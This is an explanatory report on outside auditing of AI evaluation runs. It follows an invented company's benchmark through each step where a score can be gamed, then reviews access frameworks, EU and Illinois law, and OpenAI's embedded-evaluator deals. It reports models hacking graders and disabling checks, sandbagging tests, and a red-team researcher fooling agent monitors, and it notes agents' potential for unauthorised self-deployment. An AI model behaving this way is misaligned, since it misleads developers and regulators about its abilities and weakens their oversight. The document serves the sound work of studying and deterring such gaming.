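# Third-Party Access to AI Evaluation Runs: Can Independent Auditors Detect and Deter Gaming?

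## What happens in an evaluation run, and where can the result be gamed?

AI companies test their models before and after release and publish many of the results. Customers use the scores to choose between products. Companies and governments use scores on dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, to decide what safeguards a model needs. Often the company that built the model also runs the test, and outsiders see a score and a short description of the method. Third-party access to evaluation runs means that an organisation separate from the developer can see how the score was produced. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and that most outside assessments of them rest on public information.

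An evaluation run is one execution of a test on a particular model, including the settings, full record and score. Gaming is any act by a developer or a model that makes the result misrepresent what the test's designers meant to measure. Gaming can happen at many points, which are easiest to see by following a single test from start to finish.

### From checkpoint to published score

Larch, an invented company, has a new coding model and wants a score on an invented benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models). The benchmark consists of 100 real bugs from open-source software. One bug makes an invoicing library round some totals the wrong way. Larch will later announce that its model fixed 71% of the bugs.

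Larch first picks a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in its training. The honest choice is the version customers will get, but Larch could instead test a variant it never sells, or a different variant on each benchmark. Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, is a real case. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit". Larch could also have trained the model on the 100 bugs and their fixes, which would let it recall a repair without working it out. This can be deliberate, or happen because nobody filtered the test items out of the public training code.

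A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it that gives it instructions, tools and memory during the test. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* explains that results on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, are reported for a model and an agent tool together because the tool can make a large difference to the score. Larch might build a harness that suits its own model and run its rivals' models on a generic one. It might also put a hint about rounding into the instructions. Harness-level cheating occurs when the harness gives the model answers or advantages that the test forbids, whether or not anyone intended it.

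Limits on time, memory and computing power also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running the same Claude model, in the same harness, on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks while changing only the computing resources. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with the most generous resources than with the tightest. Extra resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes and left the score within the noise. Beyond that, the model could install large software packages and run memory-intensive tests, so it solved problems it couldn't solve before. Limits on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, matter too. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved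 performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%.

The task is typically a folder with an instruction, a software environment and a test script. Since the invoicing bug is real, somebody has already fixed it in a newer version of the library, which a model with internet access can download. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found OpenAI's o3 doing this on SWE-bench Verified, a real benchmark much like Larch's. The answer can also be in the environment itself. CAISI found that models had discovered a solution to a hacking challenge in a configuration file, where it had been left by accident. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call this solution contamination. It differs from training on test items because the leak occurs during the run, so it can affect a model that finished training before the benchmark existed.

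While the model works, the harness records a transcript of the prompts, the model's outputs, and its tool calls and their results. The transcript may include the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text the model writes before it answers or acts. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A booking agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Losing or editing a transcript doesn't change Larch's score, but it removes the evidence of how the model earned it.

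The grader is the program, model or person that turns what happened in the run into a score. Suppose that Larch's grader feeds twelve invoices through the repaired code and passes the model if all twelve totals are right. A model could pass by writing a special case for each invoice and leaving the rounding broken. Real models do similar things. When OpenAI's o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, it disabled the check. On CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to hang a server by exploiting a particular flaw. Instead, it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, which was all that the grader looked for. Hamin and Edelman call this grader gaming, and they found it in at least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, against 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The wider term task-level cheating covers any case where the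 model itself satisfies the grader without doing the task, including by looking up the answer.

Larch now has to turn many passes and fails into one number. Suppose it runs the whole benchmark five times and the model fixes 66, 67, 68, 70 and 71 bugs. The mean is 68.4. In the run with 67 fixes, six tasks crashed for reasons unrelated to the model, and if Larch drops those six, the score becomes 67 out of 94, or 71%. Larch could also count a bug as fixed if any of the five attempts succeeded, which would give an even higher figure. That is a valid measure if Larch states that it scored the results this way.

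Scores normally vary between runs of the same evaluation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 transcripts on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they selected. *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings*, a statistical analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that 24 of 25 gaps between neighbours on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard were essentially noise. So a developer that reports only its best run, or the best of several variants, can climb a few places without faking any results.

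### Who games, and in which direction

Developer gaming and model gaming call for different kinds of evidence. If Larch plants a hint in the harness, somebody at Larch knows, and emails or code changes may show it. If the model special-cases the twelve invoices, Larch may not know and could publish a false score in good faith. In that case, interviews with staff would turn up nothing, but the transcript might show the special-casing.

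NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, holds that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, and does not try to settle whether the model understood that it was breaking the rules. This seems right, since a downloaded fix is uninformative about the model's repair skills in either case. NIST also describes work by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who built versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve without cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

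So far Larch has wanted a high score because it sells the product. On tests of dangerous abilities, Larch has reason to want a low score. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) explains that developers' safety plans widely use such tests to trigger further safeguards, so a model that scores too low may be released with fewer safeguards than it needs. Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest because the company that wants to release the model also judges whether it is too risky, and its safety team can come under pressure to narrow the tests or sign off early. A developer can lower a score using most of the same settings that raise it.

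| Step | Ways to raise a score | Ways to lower a score |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Test a variant that customers never get; train on test items | Test an early version, or one that refuses the tasks |
| Harness | Supply hints or answers | Leave out tools that a real attacker would have |
| Limits | Allow more time, memory or tokens than rivals had | Stop the model before it can finish |
| Task | Leave the solution within reach | Leave a necessary tool broken |
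| Grader | Accept work that only passes the checks | Reject correct answers over their format |
| Aggregation | Count the best of several attempts as one | Count crashes and refusals as inability |
| Reporting | Publish the best run | Leave out the run in which the model succeeded |

Weak testing is probably the easiest of these to defend in public, because each choice can look like an attempt to save money. AISI estimated the length of hacking tasks that frontier models complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled human. The estimate was roughly 2 hours when models had 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours when they had 50 million. On one simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model AISI tested succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a developer that stopped at 10 million would have truthfully reported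 a failure.

Refusals can have the same effect. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) cites an AISI audit in which a model used the tool for submitting answers to refuse roughly 30% of its tasks. A grader that sees only a wrong answer cannot tell whether the model was unwilling or unable to do the task. This is one reason evaluators ask for a version of the model with minimal safety training.

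Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, by a model or by those who run it. Whether models do it of their own accord is disputed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of this research, notes that in the paper that coined the term, the model was told to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. In another study, the researchers gave the model the goal of advancing mathematics, then told it that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. Such experiments show that a model can fail on purpose, but they are much weaker evidence that it would do so without such prompting.

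*Propensities Please* (2026) tests how a stronger motive affects sandbagging. The researchers added a note to ordinary data-analysis questions saying that they were a proxy for dangerous capabilities and that high performance would suggest the model could sabotage research. They also trained the model on synthetic documents to believe that the test had real consequences and that a high score would count against it. The model sandbagged on 43% of questions before this training and 96% after it. Because the researchers planted the belief themselves, the result shows how strongly such a belief can affect behaviour, but not how often a model would acquire it in normal training. To underperform selectively, a model also has to recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

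### Gaming, honest error and tuning

Many inaccurate scores involve no gaming. Software packages go missing, servers crash, and vague instructions cause graders to mark correct answers wrong. When Anthropic first ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, infrastructure errors caused as many as 6% of tasks to fail, which lowered the company's own score. Most of these failures happened because Anthropic's system killed any task as soon as it exceeded its memory allowance, while the official leaderboard's system was more lenient.

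Legitimate tuning also changes scores. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers recalibrated time, processor and memory limits, repaired faulty tasks and removed those that had become too easy to separate the models. An unchanged model can therefore score differently on the new version. Similarly, if Larch writes a better harness, sells it with the model and names it next to the score, the score describes what customers will get. The score becomes misleading if Larch keeps the harness to itself, or compares the result with those of rivals that ran under worse conditions without disclosing the difference.

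Harness-level cheating doesn't fit neatly into this division because it includes leaks that nobody intended. Whether a leak was intended matters for assigning blame but doesn't change whether anyone should rely on the result.

From the outside, these cases look alike. Larch's 71% could come from a model that reliably fixes 71 bugs in 100. It could also come from a model that averages 68 and scored higher by chance, from a run with six crashes dropped from the count, or from a model that fixed 60 bugs and downloaded the other eleven fixes. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points until the configurations have been documented and matched. Even documented settings are hard to judge without agreed norms. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that ran to March 2026, describes consistent practices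 as only beginning to emerge.

### Evaluators, audits and investigations

A third-party evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's tests. An embedded evaluator is one whose staff work for a period on the developer's premises and in its systems. In either case, the contract may include a redaction right, which lets the developer remove material from the evaluator's report before publication.

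Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or a company, such as rerunning Larch's benchmark. They use "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as that the tested checkpoint is the one on sale. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then gives assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Assurance is the degree of justified confidence that the audit gives in a claim. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

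An incident investigation begins with a known event. If Larch's model left its test environment and attacked a real server, investigators would reconstruct what it did, how it got out and who knew about it. They might uncover gaming, but their aim is to explain that one event, so they may not examine the company's other scores.

This work might detect gaming after it has happened, or deter it by leading people to expect that it will come to light. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) offers evidence on detection. Its automated detector, run on 53 transcripts that people had labelled by hand, flagged 29 of the 38 in which the model had copied its answer from a source. It also wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the model had worked the answer out. These results do not show whether a developer who expected the detector would run cleaner tests. Brundage and colleagues make both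 kinds of claim. They cite safety problems that the British and American institutes found before release and that developers then fixed, and they suggest that anticipating an independent review "may encourage" earlier investment in safeguards. The cited cases support the claim about finding problems, but the claim about anticipating review is a plausible conjecture.

An evaluation can also prevent gaming from succeeding, even if nobody detects the attempt. SWE-bench Verified's scoring system restores the original test files before grading, so the models that CAISI caught editing those files gained nothing by it.

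Showing that audits deter gaming requires comparing developers who expect inspection with similar developers who do not, using a measure of conduct that does not depend on the inspectors. Counting the cases auditors catch is not enough, because a falling count could mean that developers game less or that they have learned what auditors look for.

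## How much can outside evaluators see, and who can compel access?

An outside evaluator can catch gaming only if it leaves evidence in material the evaluator can inspect. Larch, the invented company with the 71% score, could show outsiders almost nothing or almost everything. Each kind of access reveals different kinds of gaming.

### What each kind of access exposes

An evaluator can buy access to Larch's model through the public interface, like any customer, and rerun the 100-bug test. If the model scores 60%, something about Larch's test probably differed from what customers get. Larch may have tested a variant it never sold, used a better harness or allowed more memory, and the evaluator can't tell which from the rerun alone. If Larch trained the model on the bugs, the rerun will reproduce the inflated score, because the model recalls the fixes for any user. To detect this, the evaluator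 would have to write new bugs.

The public interface is even less useful for testing dangerous abilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a released model can hide its abilities, and that caps on requests may leave too few results for a reliable estimate. Testing through the public interface also happens after the model is released, so the results come too late to affect the decision to release it.

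The raw chain of thought, as opposed to a summary, might show the model deciding to special-case the twelve invoices or to refuse a hacking task that the grader will record as a failure. It won't show anything the model doesn't write down. It also covers only the evaluator's own runs, so it can show that Larch's model tends to cheat, but not how often it cheated in the runs that produced the 71% figure.

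Developers can also supply a version without safety training, often called a "helpful-only" model, and switch off the classifiers. These are separate programs that screen prompts and answers. If Larch reported a low hacking score with its safeguards on, a retest without them would show how much of that score came from refusals. The evaluator would still have to trust that Larch changed nothing else in the version it handed over.

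Access to several checkpoints lets evaluators compare the model over time. If the score on the 100 bugs jumped between two checkpoints while the score on fresh bugs stayed flat, that would suggest training on the test. Comparing checkpoints could also reveal that Larch took its dangerous-ability results from an early, weaker version. Evaluators would learn little from the comparison about the harness, the limits or the arithmetic behind the published number.

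All of this access lets an evaluator test the model, but checking the 71% itself requires transcripts of Larch's own runs. These could show a hint in the instructions, eleven downloaded fixes or six crashed tasks that Larch left out of the count. But if Larch withholds a run, the other transcripts won't show that it is missing. A model that fails on purpose may also produce a transcript that looks like an honest failure.

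Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Activations are the internal values it computes as it runs. An evaluator with access to both can retrain the model to draw out hidden abilities, or look for internal signs that it is failing deliberately (sandbagging). Charnock and colleagues report that such methods have helped researchers find potential sandbagging in openly available models, but that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted them on a closed model. The weights are nearly useless to somebody who suspects Larch's harness, because they contain no record of time limits or discarded crashes.

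Access to internal systems means access to the test database, the code history, the monitoring tools and the staff. With it, an evaluator could find a run that Larch never mentioned, or the code change that added the hint. Most developer gaming probably leaves some trace in these systems, but the evaluator needs time to search and some idea of where to look.

### Three proposed levels for Europe

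The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories should give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define the word beyond listing three possible meanings: best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each, called AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

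| | AL1: "best practice" | AL2: "the state of the art" | AL3: "more innovative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, raw chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, token probabilities | Activations, gradients, custom training methods |
| Settings | System prompt, tools and permissions | Sampling settings, non-public tool configurations | Design of the harness |
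| Developer's own tests | Assertions about the runs | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Some of the AL2 and AL3 items make tests more precise. Token probabilities, for example, show how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text, so an evaluator can estimate how often it would give a particular answer without sampling hundreds of responses. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses.

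The row on the developer's own tests matters most for gaming. At the lowest access level, the developer provides only an assertion, which can be a simple yes or no. In an example from Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI attested to METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Larch could give a similar attestation in good faith without knowing that its model had downloaded eleven fixes. At AL2, Larch would describe its method, and an evaluator might learn that it excludes crashed tasks. The evaluator would need AL3 access to see which tasks crashed and whether the exclusions were fair.

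Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to see transcripts because they help verify reported results and identify misleading ones. But they worry that a transcript may contain details about pathogens, harness designs or weaknesses in safeguards. They suggest redacting sensitive material that isn't central to the result, restricting the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security, and using confidentiality agreements.

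The levels are better suited to measuring dangerous abilities than to checking published scores. Someone who doubts Larch's 71% would learn far more from the transcripts than from gradients, the signals that guide a model's training, yet both require AL3. The scheme does let a company choose a different level for each row. Larch could offer AL1 access to the model and AL3 information about its tests, which would probably expose more developer gaming than the reverse.

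Other kinds of access can lose their value if evaluators have too little time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. Even receiving thousands of transcripts on the first day would not help them much in that time.

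Charnock and colleagues argue that frontier companies could clearly provide AL2 access today. They expect the levels to change. They based them on public information about current practice, so companies may already give evaluators more access than the scheme assumes.

### The security case for limits

Developers have reasons to restrict access that are unrelated to hiding bad results. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, gives the fullest treatment of these reasons. It draws on three workshops and expert consultations, which together involved 39 people, including staff from frontier developers. Google supported the project, which is a potential conflict of interest because the paper lists dangers that evaluators might pose to companies like Google.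 It still concludes that access needs controls matched to specific threats, and explicitly rejects blanket restriction.

Their access–risk matrix has a row for each kind of access and a column for each kind of harm. Theft means an adversary obtains a working copy of the model. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the developer's methods to build something similar. Manipulation changes the model, for instance by planting a backdoor, while a safety bypass gets past its safeguards without changing it. The remaining columns cover real-world misuse, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after the evaluation should have ended.

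A rating of "high" means the access is a primary mechanism for the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access meaningfully helps, and "low" means it contributes indirectly. Some of the ratings follow, with a dash where Hurel and colleagues mark a combination as not applicable.

| Kind of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Persistent access |
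|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | High |

Even plain queries carry some risk, because a competitor can systematically collect a model's answers and train a copy on them. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, and queries and evaluation data the least dangerous.

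That last judgment is hard to reconcile with reserving a developer's test records for the highest level of access. The main danger in the evaluation row is that sensitive findings leak by accident, and the matrix shows no route from evaluation data to theft of the model. But the row covers material with very different risks. A transcript in which a model gives correct advice on a pathogen is much more hazardous than a table of scores, and any transcript may reveal parts of a proprietary harness. For Larch's invoice bug, the risk is mostly commercial. The security argument therefore seems to support redacting by subject or making evaluators read transcripts on the premises, but it gives much less support to withholding transcripts altogether.

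The evidence behind the ratings is uneven, and Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. They say that some of the threats are theoretical and that their real-world examples don't necessarily involve evaluators. One example that comes close is LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Access for vetted outsiders can therefore lead to a leak, but Meta had given out copies of the model. A developer can avoid doing so by having evaluators work through an interface or on the developer's own machines.

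Hurel and colleagues recommend controls such as isolated hardware for work on model weights, credentials that expire automatically, vetting of evaluators' staff, and rules for destroying data. They also recommend logging evaluators' sessions. Logging protects the developer but can weaken the test. If Larch logs everything an evaluator does, it can read the evaluator's private test questions and could train its next model on them.

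The two frameworks use the same labels differently. RUSI's version builds on the one by Charnock and colleagues but moves raw chain of thought and system prompts from AL1 to AL2. A company's announcement of "AL1 access" is therefore unclear unless it also lists what the evaluators received.

### What METR received

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and listed what the company had provided. METR had access through an interface to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI also shared the raw chain of thought, a guide for outside assessors on setting up its Codex harness, updated answers to a risk questionnaire, some benchmark scores, and information about incidents involving the model inside the company.

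In the terms of Charnock and colleagues, this is roughly AL1 access to the model, with some information beyond it. METR's listed access doesn't include weights, activations or transcripts of OpenAI's own tests. METR could read the transcripts of its own runs, and it detected so much cheating in them that it did not consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust. It instead based its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's listed access would not have let it trace those scores back to the runs that produced them.

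The terms of publication also limited METR's independence. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR says the two sides informally understood that the review would check for confidential material, not judge the conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, and it was free to publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public.

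According to a footnote, OpenAI had the legal right to block METR from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, though it calls the arrangement an excellent step forward. The warning seems fair. OpenAI apparently didn't use this right to alter any conclusion, but an informal understanding protects METR only while both sides want to keep it, and the pressure to abandon it would be greatest when a finding was most damaging.

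METR also describes a limit that better contract terms would not remove. If future models show fewer signs of bad behaviour, that could mean they behave better or that they have learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't determine which explanation is correct, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

METR had come closer to that kind of access a few months earlier, for its first Frontier Risk Report (May 2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they use those models in their own work. The companies also told METR about incidents and monitoring arrangements. METR combined this with six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and public information.

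Access to internal models closes off one way to mislead outside evaluators. If they see only the product on sale, a company can keep a more capable or worse-behaved model internally without disclosing it. The report also assessed each company's use of AI over a period, whereas most risk assessments cover one model at its release.

The strongest evidence in the report came from a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Standing in for an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but found that they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The weakest evidence was the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look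 legible, which Larch could also state without showing evaluators any files.

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small unauthorised deployment of themselves, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR said its broad and deep access let it state this without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It made this claim in an update to its supporters, where some enthusiasm is to be expected. METR was also investigating whether AI agents could escape control inside the companies, rather than auditing test scores, and access that suits that question may leave the companies' published benchmark results unchecked.

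### What European law can compel

OpenAI and the other three companies chose to give METR access and negotiated the terms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can now demand access from unwilling companies. The AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and stricter duties for developers whose models pose "systemic risk" (roughly, large-scale harm). The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission's AI Office can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with support from a panel of 60 independent experts.

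The milder of the Commission's two powers lets it request the documentation that the Act obliges developers to keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, which reproduces the provision. Transcripts of a developer's tests could well qualify, because the Act obliges developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate and adversarially test them, and it is hard to judge from a summary alone whether a developer has done that properly.

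The second power lets the Commission test the model. *Article 92*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, allows an evaluation if the information already gathered is insufficient to assess compliance or if the Commission wants to investigate systemic risk. The Commission may do the work itself or appoint independent experts. Before asking for access, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing.

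The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the kinds of access that evaluators may receive, including source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction. Access may extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach, and the developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission adopted the final text on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

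On paper this goes beyond AL3, but the regulation does not mention transcripts of past runs. A developer could argue that Article 92 covers access to a model, and that logs of past tests are not part of the model. The Commission could answer that employees can open those logs and that the regulation allows access at employee level. It could also request the logs as information under Article 91. The power therefore probably covers a developer's evaluation runs, but a developer that wanted to withhold them would have grounds to object.

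Under the regulation, the Commission may also require a developer to disable any logging that could track the Commission's use of the model, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A private evaluator would have to negotiate for the same protection.

Finding experts may be harder than getting access. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts between the expert and the developer concerned, or any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but the rule puts the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models at a disadvantage, because they got much of that experience by working with the companies.

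Developers of general-purpose models that refuse can be fined under the Act up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

The Commission has started with requests for information, which it sent in late August. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. The Commission did not name the companies, and a request does not mean it has found wrongdoing. Models that reached the market before August 2025 have a transitional period, so not every model faces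 the same duties yet.

The Code of Practice gives evaluators less. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, and notes that the Code is a way to show compliance with the law, not a replacement for it. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring signatories to give evaluation teams past evaluation results where appropriate for the risk and the method. They read it as also requiring signatories, after release, to give external evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought. Past "results" could mean a page of scores or the full runs, and whether an evaluator could catch Larch dropping its crashed tasks depends largely on which is meant.

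The AI Office is still working out what to expect of outside evaluators. Its workshop report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, covers evaluators' qualifications and independence. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators. Open questions include what access these evaluators should have and on what grounds a developer might redact or delay their reports.

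### What American states require

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A developer covered by the audit rule must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

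The requirement applies to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency enforce the law, and private citizens cannot sue under it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit duty starts only on 1 January 2028.

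Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audits as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. How far the audits verify test results depends on what counts as compliance. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, secure their models and use third-party evaluations. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments before deploying new models. The bill sets rules for audit access and for reporting, retaining and publishing the results, but the summary does not mention evaluation runs or transcripts.

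Suppose Larch's framework promises a hacking test before every release. An auditor of compliance might check whether Larch ran the test, whether the right person signed it off and whether the published summary matches the internal report. Larch could pass all three checks even if the model refused a third of the tasks and the grader recorded the refusals as inability. To catch that, the auditor would have to treat the accuracy of the result as part of compliance and insist on examining the runs. The access rules may allow this, but an auditor hired by Larch may not be eager to insist. Illinois guarantees an audit every year, but the audit is narrower than a European evaluation and the developer chooses the auditor. The European Commission, by contrast, can choose its own experts and order a new test of the model, but it has no duty to evaluate any particular developer.

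California and New York require less than Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act as closely following the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states require large developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither requires annual independent audits. Both laws may still discourage outright lies, because regulators and whistleblowers can compare a company's conduct with its published policy. But a developer can meet the disclosure requirements without hiring an outsider to examine an evaluation run.

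## What terms govern evaluators who work inside AI companies?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily pledged to give independent embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's. The European Commission can now demand similar access by law. Anthropic made its pledge first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Altman's pledge came after details emerged of a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

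The companies also made promises about publication. According to Reuters, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that external evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

An evaluator with employee-level access at Larch could open the test database and find the six crashed tasks that Larch left out of the count. They could then search the company's messages for the discussion about leaving those tasks out and ask whoever made the decision. An evaluator limited to approved files and contacts could do this only if Larch had approved the right ones.

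### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for what it calls the first phase of embedded assessments. One was METR, which had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The others were Apollo Research and Transluce, which also study how models misbehave, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a post in which OpenAI promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI also said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the Trump administration.

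The table compares the main terms. A dash means that public accounts leave a term unclear. Reinforcement learning, which appears in METR's column, is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against the developer, and whether safeguards would catch it | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch bad behaviour |
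| Duration | Four months | – | – | Six weeks from early December |
| Staff | Six | Interpretability researchers, number unclear | – | Number unclear; OpenAI approves each person |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models, with checkpoints | "Deep access" to internal models | Checkpoints from the chosen run | A handful, including at least one internal-only model |
| Transcripts | Training runs, with reasoning and rewards where available | – | Training and evaluation transcripts from the chosen run | A large number from earlier training and evaluation runs |
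| Contact with employees | Staff OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | – | – | – |
| Redaction | Confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential material | Confidential material | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings as the work progresses; main audience is OpenAI's researchers | Findings, after redaction | One report, covering released models only |
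| Escalation | – | – | – | OpenAI executives, then a board committee |

METR seems to have the most freedom to decide what to look for. It sets its own priorities within the chosen training run, searches the records and designs experiments to draw out bad behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. But it can't choose a different run. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that the scope of METR's second assessment, on whether OpenAI's monitoring recognises bad behaviour, was still under discussion.

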